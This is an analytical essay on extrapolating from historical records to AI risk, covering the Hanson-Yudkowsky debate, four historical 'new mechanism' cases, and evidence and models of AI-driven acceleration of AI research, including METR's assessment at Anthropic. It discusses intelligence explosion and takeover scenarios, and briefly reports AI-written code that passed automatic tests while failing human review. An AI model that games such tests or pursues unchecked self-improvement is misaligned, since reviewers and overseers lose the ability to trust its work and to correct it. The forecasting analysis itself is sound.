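Hanson objects to this way of arguing because he thinks it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms, theories and abstractions. By an abstraction he means a concept that keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest, as "self-improvement" does. Many of these inventions would fit any distant event, and there is almost no evidence from the event to check them against. He therefore thinks new concepts should first prove useful on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence. A physicist who explains the huge voids between galaxies with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby. A theory of how Einstein reached his insights should also explain more ordinary ones.

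The arithmetic about chips supports this objection. Changing one assumption, how much harder each doubling is than the last, moved the result from 36 months to 72 and then to no acceleration. Hanson told Yudkowsky that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. He also pointed out that several things can each help the next to grow, in a loop, without growth accelerating. He preferred concepts from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades.

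Hanson used the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a familiar case of tools that improve tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968. Few groups have had such a head start with such a general technology. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had not sped up his own engineering enough to make the improvement self-sustaining. If he is right, the case cannot show what would happen with a stronger feedback loop.

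Hanson has kept to this position. In the essay *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested concepts. He suggests finding real examples that a concept should apply to and checking whether the claims made with it are true of them. When two concepts cover the same subject, one can also check whether they lead to the same conclusions.

Yudkowsky answers by asking how someone watching the Earth before humans existed could have predicted them using only concepts already tested by then. Hanson concedes that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This shows that someone following Hanson's rule can miss the most important events, but not that someone using untested concepts would have predicted them. Yudkowsky wonders whether, on seeing the first molecule that copied itself, he would have foreseen birds and humans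 or expected it to spread no further than its tidal pool.

His second argument is stronger. Past data usually fit more than one concept, so a concept that works on familiar cases may not be the right one to extend to new ones. The calendar version of Moore's law and the version based on researchers' time both fit the whole record. A forecaster who projects the calendar trend into a world with much faster researchers is also assuming something about what causes the trend, though this is easy to overlook.

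One can also test the parts of a mechanism without having seen them combined. Yudkowsky's example is the death of Socrates. One can predict that hemlock will kill him because it has killed other people, or because of what it does to the connection between nerves and muscles. Chemists who know how similar molecules behave could make the second kind of prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

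The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, is an example. As the team drew out a control rod in steps, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off every time. Yudkowsky recounts that Fermi then ordered the rod drawn out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. None of the earlier steps had produced a self-sustaining reaction. Fermi could set that record aside because he already understood neutrons and uranium well, which is roughly what Hanson asks for. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well, so he limits himself to rough predictions.

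### Steel's way out of the circle

Hanson and Yudkowsky both have to judge whether a world with advanced AI will resemble the past in the ways that matter to their arguments. Hanson's argument depends on economic growth continuing to work in much the same way, and Yudkowsky's depends on research responding to faster thinking as it would today. Neither can check this without already knowing a good deal about the world he is trying to predict, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

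Trott points out that if we assume two cases are alike unless someone knows of a relevant difference, extrapolation is easiest to justify when people know least, because they then know of the fewest differences. A sceptic about AI risk therefore needs a better argument than that nobody has yet proved AI is different. But assuming that cases differ until someone proves them alike would rule out almost every forecast based on experience.

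Steel's main example of comparing only selected stages is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and researchers could not ethically feed it to people to see whether they responded like rats or like mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer.

The researchers compared how mice, rats and humans break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all three, but in the second, mice make the poison harmless much more effectively than rats or humans do. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation that the researchers had found in rats. They could therefore conclude that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without following the whole path from poison to tumour in a living person.

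This solution has limits when the cause has not yet acted. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, observes that people had already eaten aflatoxin, so researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred. Planning a new policy is harder. If free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, an official may want to know whether they would do the same in another where nobody has ever had one. Statistics from the second region cannot show whether people there would sleep under the nets or fish with them, as some people elsewhere have. Handing out nets there to see what happens would answer the question directly, but it would also make the first region's results unnecessary.

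Khosrowi suggests looking for other kinds of evidence about the separate stages. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. The residents' answers may be unreliable, and even good answers are unlikely to show how large the effect would be. But they can show that an essential stage would probably fail.

Forecasts about self-improving AI are in a similar position to the region without nets. We have no record of how such systems affect human survival, but people can examine some of the stages separately. They can find out how much of the time spent on a new chip goes on thinking, and they can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Any route to extinction has to end with something that kills everyone, and the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that stage. Evidence about it would bear on the forecast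 even if nobody could say how quickly the AI had improved itself.

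## Four earlier claims that a new mechanism made the record irrelevant

People have often claimed that a new mechanism made the record irrelevant, and we now know how some of those claims turned out. Four well-documented ones concern atomic bombs, self-replicating machines, genetically altered bacteria and black holes made in a particle collider.

### The nuclear chain reaction

Before 1945 every explosive got its energy from chemical reactions. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Anyone who took chemical explosives as the reference class would have given a bomb thousands of times stronger almost no chance.

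The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. Neutrons are uncharged particles found in the nuclei of atoms. Szilard reasoned that if a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each split could cause two others. The physicist Edward Teller explained in an interview for Web of Stories that two neutrons become four, then eight, reaching a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Szilard warned of a small but real possibility of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

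Physicists already knew that nuclei held enormous energy, but most saw no way to release it in quantity. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed the idea as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he was talking about what was possible with the means and knowledge of the time. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Einstein compared the attempt to "shooting in the dark at scarce birds".

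These doubts were reasonable, because Szilard could not name an element that behaved as he needed. Beryllium, an early candidate, failed, and Weart confirms that the mechanisms Szilard was considering in the mid-1930s would not have worked. A sceptic in 1935 could have correctly rejected every version of the mechanism proposed so far, but could not have ruled out the elements that nobody had tested. Szilard was working through them and had not yet reached uranium when other scientists discovered, in December 1938, that neutrons split it.

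Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered Szilard's warnings with "Nuts!" By one account, Fermi had calculated the size of the hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He soon decided this would never happen, because each atom that split would probably release too few neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed Fermi for a probability. Fermi said 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

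The dispute now depended on a number physicists could measure. A chain reaction keeps going only if each split causes more than one further split on average, after allowing for neutrons that escape or enter nuclei without splitting them. At an average of 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about five after fifty rounds, while at 1.1 they grow to about 117,000. In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris detected neutrons from split uranium. Fermi and Szilard's group estimated about two neutrons per split, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. The true figure is about 2.5.

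Even then, Bohr and the Paris team doubted that anyone would build a bomb for many years. Weart thinks they were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, concluded that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, for a much smaller bomb. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, observes that Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" remark. In August 1945 the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb with about 21,000. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. The research group AI Impacts calculates in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that this jump would have taken about seven thousand years at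 the earlier rate of progress.

Szilard's claim passes all three tests. No chemical explosive had used the energy of the nucleus, uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and the effect on explosive power was enormous. Physicists knew roughly how large the effect would be before they knew whether a chain reaction was possible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that even the worst possible nuclear weapon would be far more explosive than any chemical one, because nuclear reactions involve so much more energy. The main uncertainty was whether anyone could release that energy, which experiments could settle.

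The same mechanism had much less effect on the price of an explosion. By AI Impacts' rough estimate, in 2014 dollars, an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is loose because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. Still, a forecaster relying on chemical explosives would have predicted the cost of destruction in 1945 far better than its scale.

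### Self-replicating assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by moving reactive molecules precisely into place. An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which would turn one machine into

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

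Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, describes the risk that machines able to feed on their surroundings would quickly convert the natural environment worldwide into copies of themselves. This scenario became known as grey goo. The obvious reference class was earlier manufacturing technology. Factories had poisoned rivers and injured workers, but none of their products had ever spread by copying itself.

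Self-copying was new for machines but not for living things. Bacteria have been copying themselves for more than three billion years without turning everything else into bacteria, because they run short of food and other organisms compete with them or eat them. Drexler thought that machines made of tougher materials might outcompete natural organisms. That is hard to know without such a machine, and people disagreed about whether anyone could build one.

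The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in 2001 that nobody could build a molecular assembler. He said that a machine would need several tiny "fingers" to control a chemical reaction atom by atom, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to release the atoms they held. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that cells already build proteins precisely without them. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel, and that pushing two molecules together seldom produces the desired reaction. Drexler said his machines would resemble a factory more than a cell. Smalley had found serious difficulties but had not proved that every design would fail, and Drexler had no working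 assembler.

An argument about why anyone would want free-roaming replicators further weakened the case for the runaway scenario. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Its message, according to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that systems that do not replicate themselves can manufacture at the molecular scale more simply and efficiently.

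A free replicator would have to carry its own instructions, move around, find raw materials and turn them into usable parts. A molecular factory could get its instructions from a computer and purified chemicals from a supply line, with its machinery fixed in place. It could still make the parts for a second factory, so production could double repeatedly, but a factory that lost its supplies would stop. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible, but argued that somebody would have to build one on purpose, which would be very difficult and bring little benefit.

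Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the claim has failed so far because its mechanism doesn't exist. We still don't know how far replicators would spread if someone made them. Precautions probably had little to do with the outcome, because nobody was close to building the machines they covered. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces proposals for safeguards from Drexler's book to a set of guidelines completed around 2000. Drexler complained in 2004 that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition over the technology.

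### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Many used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that *E. coli* carrying the wrong genes could transmit cancer. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), the biochemist Paul Berg, whose laboratory had joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes in 1972, also recalls fears of bacteria that might resist antibiotics or produce dangerous toxins.

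Earlier laboratory accidents were a natural reference class, and most had harmed only people in or near the building. The reason to distrust that record was that altered organisms could multiply after they escaped, from a few bacteria to billions, whereas a spilled chemical becomes weaker as it spreads.

In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this voluntary moratorium the first in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes them as excited by the prospect of new drugs and terrified of creating diseases by accident. Berg admits that they had little data to base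 a decision on. The attendees concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

The mechanism was less new than it seemed. Laboratories had long grown dangerous organisms that could multiply outside them, and in 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory, which led to two deaths. Moving genes between unrelated species was a new laboratory technique, but biologists later found that such exchanges also happen in nature. Berg says the worry about crossing natural breeding barriers then largely disappeared.

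Researchers also tested whether the altered bacteria were dangerous. In the mid-1970s volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it generally survived in their guts for only a few days. An NIH team then put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice. In 1979 the team reported that the mice had not caught the virus. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

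This record is harder to interpret because scientists took precautions. The guidelines required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for work that seemed risky, and they banned some experiments. If these measures prevented a disaster, the lack of one does not show that the fears were mistaken. However, the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and the research then expanded enormously without the feared epidemics. The mouse experiment is also informative despite the precautions, because the mice received the bacteria directly and containment could not protect them.

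Hundreds of millions of harmless experiments are also weak evidence about the few most dangerous ones. With 100 million experiments and no disasters, the Jeffreys prior gives a risk of about one in 200 million per experiment, but only if all the experiments are alike. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus made the virus kill mice that normally resist the disease, including some they had vaccinated. So the new mechanism could make a germ more dangerous, though it did not do so in the ordinary research that people had worried about in 1974.

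### Black holes at particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was designed to collide protons at an energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Ordinary gravity is far too weak to form a black hole in such a collision. But in some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity strong at very short distances, and the collider might then produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one would survive, sink into the Earth and consume it. Earlier accelerators had done no harm, but on this view their record was irrelevant because none had been powerful enough to make a black hole.

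Physicists replied that nature had been making such collisions for billions of years. Cosmic rays are particles that reach the Earth from space, some with far more energy than anything in the collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted those energetic enough to match the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area in square centimetres and its age in seconds gives

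(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two largest detectors. Natural collisions had already equalled the whole programme's total about 100,000 times over on Earth and about a billion times over on the Sun.

This reply left out the speed of the collision products. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In the collider, the beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a few of the products might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A fast black hole with no electric charge would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival does not show that a slow one would be harmless.

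Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They make a series of arguments, assuming at each step that the previous one has failed.

1. A microscopic black hole should decay almost at once, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate, and more general principles of quantum mechanics also imply that such a heavy object would break up into lighter particles.
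2. If it did not decay, it would usually have an electric charge, because charged particles had formed it. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped many black holes made by cosmic rays. Both are still here.
3. If it somehow lost its charge but still did not decay, its growth would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine.
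4. If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs. These are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

The ranges in the last two steps overlap, so no distance leaves the Earth in danger. The white dwarfs are also better evidence than the Earth's survival, because astronomers would still be here to notice if old white dwarfs were missing.

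The argument still depends on astronomy. A star's magnetic field can weaken incoming cosmic rays, and heavy nuclei are less likely than protons to produce black holes. Giddings and Mangano used pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. They also argued from neutron stars, which are even denser, but considered this argument less certain because it required either enough light cosmic rays or a stream of high-energy neutrinos that nobody had yet measured.

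A safety argument can also contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) average the risk an argument calculates with the risk if the argument is wrong, weighting each by its probability. A forecaster who is unsure whether a mechanism matters can do the same. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. In a real example they give, the safety case for an earlier American collider did not allow for the fact that only people on a surviving planet could look at the evidence, and the collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

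*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the LHC assessment contained an error, based on error rates in scientific articles. But many such errors would not affect a paper's conclusion, and an error in the argument would not mean that stable black holes exist. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several partly independent arguments, because a mistake in one need not affect the others. But they thought the safety report should not be the final word, since nobody had a well-supported estimate of the risk if all the arguments failed.

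The reassurance also applies only up to a certain energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider. Cosmic rays need about 50 times as much energy to match that collider as to match the LHC, and rays that energetic are much rarer. They could rule out stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones they found "some loophole" that further observations might close.

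The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010. In *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) searched data from 2016 to 2018 for the sprays of particles that decaying black holes would leave. It found no evidence of them and excluded black holes with masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model. This is evidence that the mechanism is absent, though mainly for black holes that decay. The Earth's survival since 2010 adds little evidence against stable ones, because in one of the scenarios that worried Giddings and Mangano most, with two extra dimensions, a black hole might need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. The case against stable black holes therefore still depends on evidence from stars.

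### Where the claims held and where they failed

| Mechanism | Absent from the past cases? | Present in the new case? | Did it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Yes | Yes, once physicists tried uranium | Greatly for explosive power, much less for cost |
| Self-replicating assemblers | Yes among machines, no among living things | Not so far | Nobody has been able to test it |
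| Recombinant DNA | Only in part | Yes | Not in ordinary research, though some altered viruses were more dangerous |
| Collider black holes | Yes among accelerators, probably not among natural collisions if such black holes can form | No sign of it | Old stars suggest that it would not |

Precedents in nature weakened three of the claims. Bacteria copy themselves, genes move between species, and cosmic rays collide at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. But a natural precedent has to resemble the new case in the ways that matter. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago. The reaction released its energy slowly and never caused an explosion. If physicists had known about it in 1939, some might have cited it as proof that uranium was safe. Comparing cosmic rays with the collider carried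 a similar risk until Giddings and Mangano addressed the difference in speed.

The lack of a working example did not reliably show that a mechanism would fail. In 1935 Szilard had no element that could sustain a chain reaction, just as Drexler had no assembler in 2004. But Szilard could state what he was looking for and test the elements one at a time, and physicists already knew how much energy a success would release. Neither Drexler's critics nor his supporters had a comparable measurement that would soon settle whether an assembler could work, or how well one would survive outdoors.

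In the other disputes, too, the most useful evidence came from checking one stage of the mechanism. The NIH team tested whether bacteria could pass on a tumour virus, and Giddings and Mangano checked whether dense stars had survived. Neither had to wait to see whether the feared disaster would happen.

### Why these cases give no success rate

Only the nuclear claim clearly succeeded, and four cases are too few to show how often such claims are right. Even if the four had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to about 81%. They were also selected by fame, since people remember the chain reaction for working and the other three for being frightening. Thousands of inventors must have claimed that a new principle would overturn the record in their field, and most of those claims are forgotten.

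A fair sample would have to start from documents of the time, such as patent applications, research proposals and records of public hearings. Researchers would choose a period and take every claim that met a fixed definition, or a random selection of them, before finding out what happened. The definition would have to specify the record, the mechanism, the outcome and a deadline. Szilard's claim, dated to 1935, succeeds if the deadline is ten years but not if it is five.

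People who don't know the results should then judge how strong each claim looked when it was made. Unsettled claims and claims where precautions might have prevented the outcome would each need their own category. The researchers should also record any probabilities given at the time. Fermi's 10% estimate was not necessarily wrong just because the chain reaction worked. To judge forecasts like his, researchers would need to collect many of them and check whether about one in ten came true.

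The sample would also need cases in which nobody mentioned a new mechanism. Suppose the record is a bad guide in 10% of the cases where someone mentions one. If it is also a bad guide in 10% of the other cases, a forecaster learns nothing from the mention of a mechanism. If it is a bad guide in only 2% of them, the mention is a useful warning, even though nine in ten such warnings are false.

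## Recursive self-improvement as the missing mechanism

The best-known claim of this kind is that AI will take over the work of improving AI, and nobody can yet settle it. In the 1965 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

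In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Good's argument shows how improvement could continue without people, but not that each step would come sooner than the last. A machine that is 10% better might take twice as long to find the next 10%. Good also started from a machine that beats people at everything, but the process can begin while AI does only part of the research and people do the rest.

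### Tools that improve tools

Recursive self-improvement is very old in a weak form. Lathes cut the parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous one. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2008 about how much such precedents prove. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep using its tools to improve one another until it could more or less take over the world, and he asked what evidence would make such a plan believable.

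The closest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart, who wanted to make people better at solving hard problems of every kind, including the design of better tools. Nielsen (2015) quotes him describing his aim as "a way of life in an integrated domain", in contrast to "isolated clever tricks". His laboratory never took off, but the computer industry arguably carried out his plan. For fifty years it has used each generation of machines and software to build the next, and nobody could now design a leading chip by hand.

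This makes the first of the three questions harder for critics of the base rate. If the mechanism is that a technology helps to improve itself, some past technologies had it and humanity survived them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) points out that an AI system might "build its successor" merely by proposing many small changes to its design, testing them and keeping the ones that work. AutoML software has long done something similar, so AI research has its own precedent. At the other extreme, an AI system might replace the creativity of all the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into improving AI.

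In every earlier loop in which tools helped to make better tools, people decided what to try next. Better tools did not make those people think much faster or increase their number, even when the tools were as remarkable as the software Engelbart's engineers had. A loop that needs no human researchers would remove that limit, and no past technology has had one. Natural selection improved animals for hundreds of millions of years without researchers, but the animals did not redesign themselves. Critics of the base rate therefore have a good case that the mechanism was missing in the past if they mean a loop without people, but a poor one if they mean any tool that helps to make better tools.

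### Faster coding and faster research

Whether AI has the mechanism also depends on which version of recursive self-improvement one means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

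Finished work grows more slowly than the amount of code written. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineering, and the rest was tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it and maintaining it. Suppose a job takes 24 hours, eight of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the job takes 17 hours, so the engineer works about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 16 hours of other work. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reached it when its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and Claude now reviews every proposed change as well.

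Surveys of researchers can cover AI's effect on their whole job, but people estimate that effect badly. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2025) also found that on some of the trial's tasks, code written by an AI agent often passed every automatic test but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people's estimates may still be unreliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed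 its questions.

Some of Anthropic's tests measure research skills directly. In one, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

Another test used an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the researchers closed. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

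Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 as better 64% of the time. But on another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. The models were improving at finding alternatives to people's mistakes, but this doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes on their own.

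### METR's measurement at Anthropic

These tests do not show how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

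The main measure was an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

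Progress could also have sped up for reasons other than AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

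The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* soon after the report appeared. On a public index of the same kind, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to explain that jump. Anthropic's pace didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

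This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR's own view of late 2025 partly agrees with it. A single new training method should raise the pace of progress once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research could raise it repeatedly. A second jump at Anthropic, without a new method or a surge in computing power, would be strong evidence for recursive self-improvement. A steady pace would be weaker evidence against it, because researchers may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress from slowing.

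### Why researchers may be ten times faster

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because of better software and because of more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in all. To reach four units with the same growth in compute, software has to contribute three. Software progress must therefore triple for the total to double. Cotra puts the likely range at two to three times, allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.
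2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, AI has to add more and more labour, which brings the estimate to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The calculation assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, but it explains how a researcher can feel ten times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast. Citing the eightfold increase in code as the speed of AI progress leaves out all these steps.

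The report changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's share of the acceleration made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their simple extrapolations put this between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Other forecasters had also expected less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

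As of late 2026, AI does a large share of the work of improving AI, though people still choose most of the problems. That is much more than Engelbart's tools ever did. AI does not yet improve itself without people, so that form of the mechanism is still a forecast, but a much better supported one than it was in 2024.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Even a loop without people need not lead to an explosion. The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let E be all the research effort made so far, and let S be the level of the software, meaning how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. A simple model connects them by

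S = E^r.

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when total effort doubles once. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI supplies the effort in proportion to S, the work also goes twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

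Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the factor is about 0.71, so the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Some physical or mathematical limit would stop the process earlier. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2 and the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research in both cases.

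| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 180 |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 41 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 |

In the example of chip designers running on their own chips, every doubling took the same amount of work, so r is unlimited.

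The model also shows why the record of human research cannot rule out an explosion. If a fixed number of people do the work and r is 2, successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. The field would seem to be running out of ideas, and it could keep up a steady pace only by hiring more and more people. Yet with the same r, progress would speed up once AI supplied the research effort.

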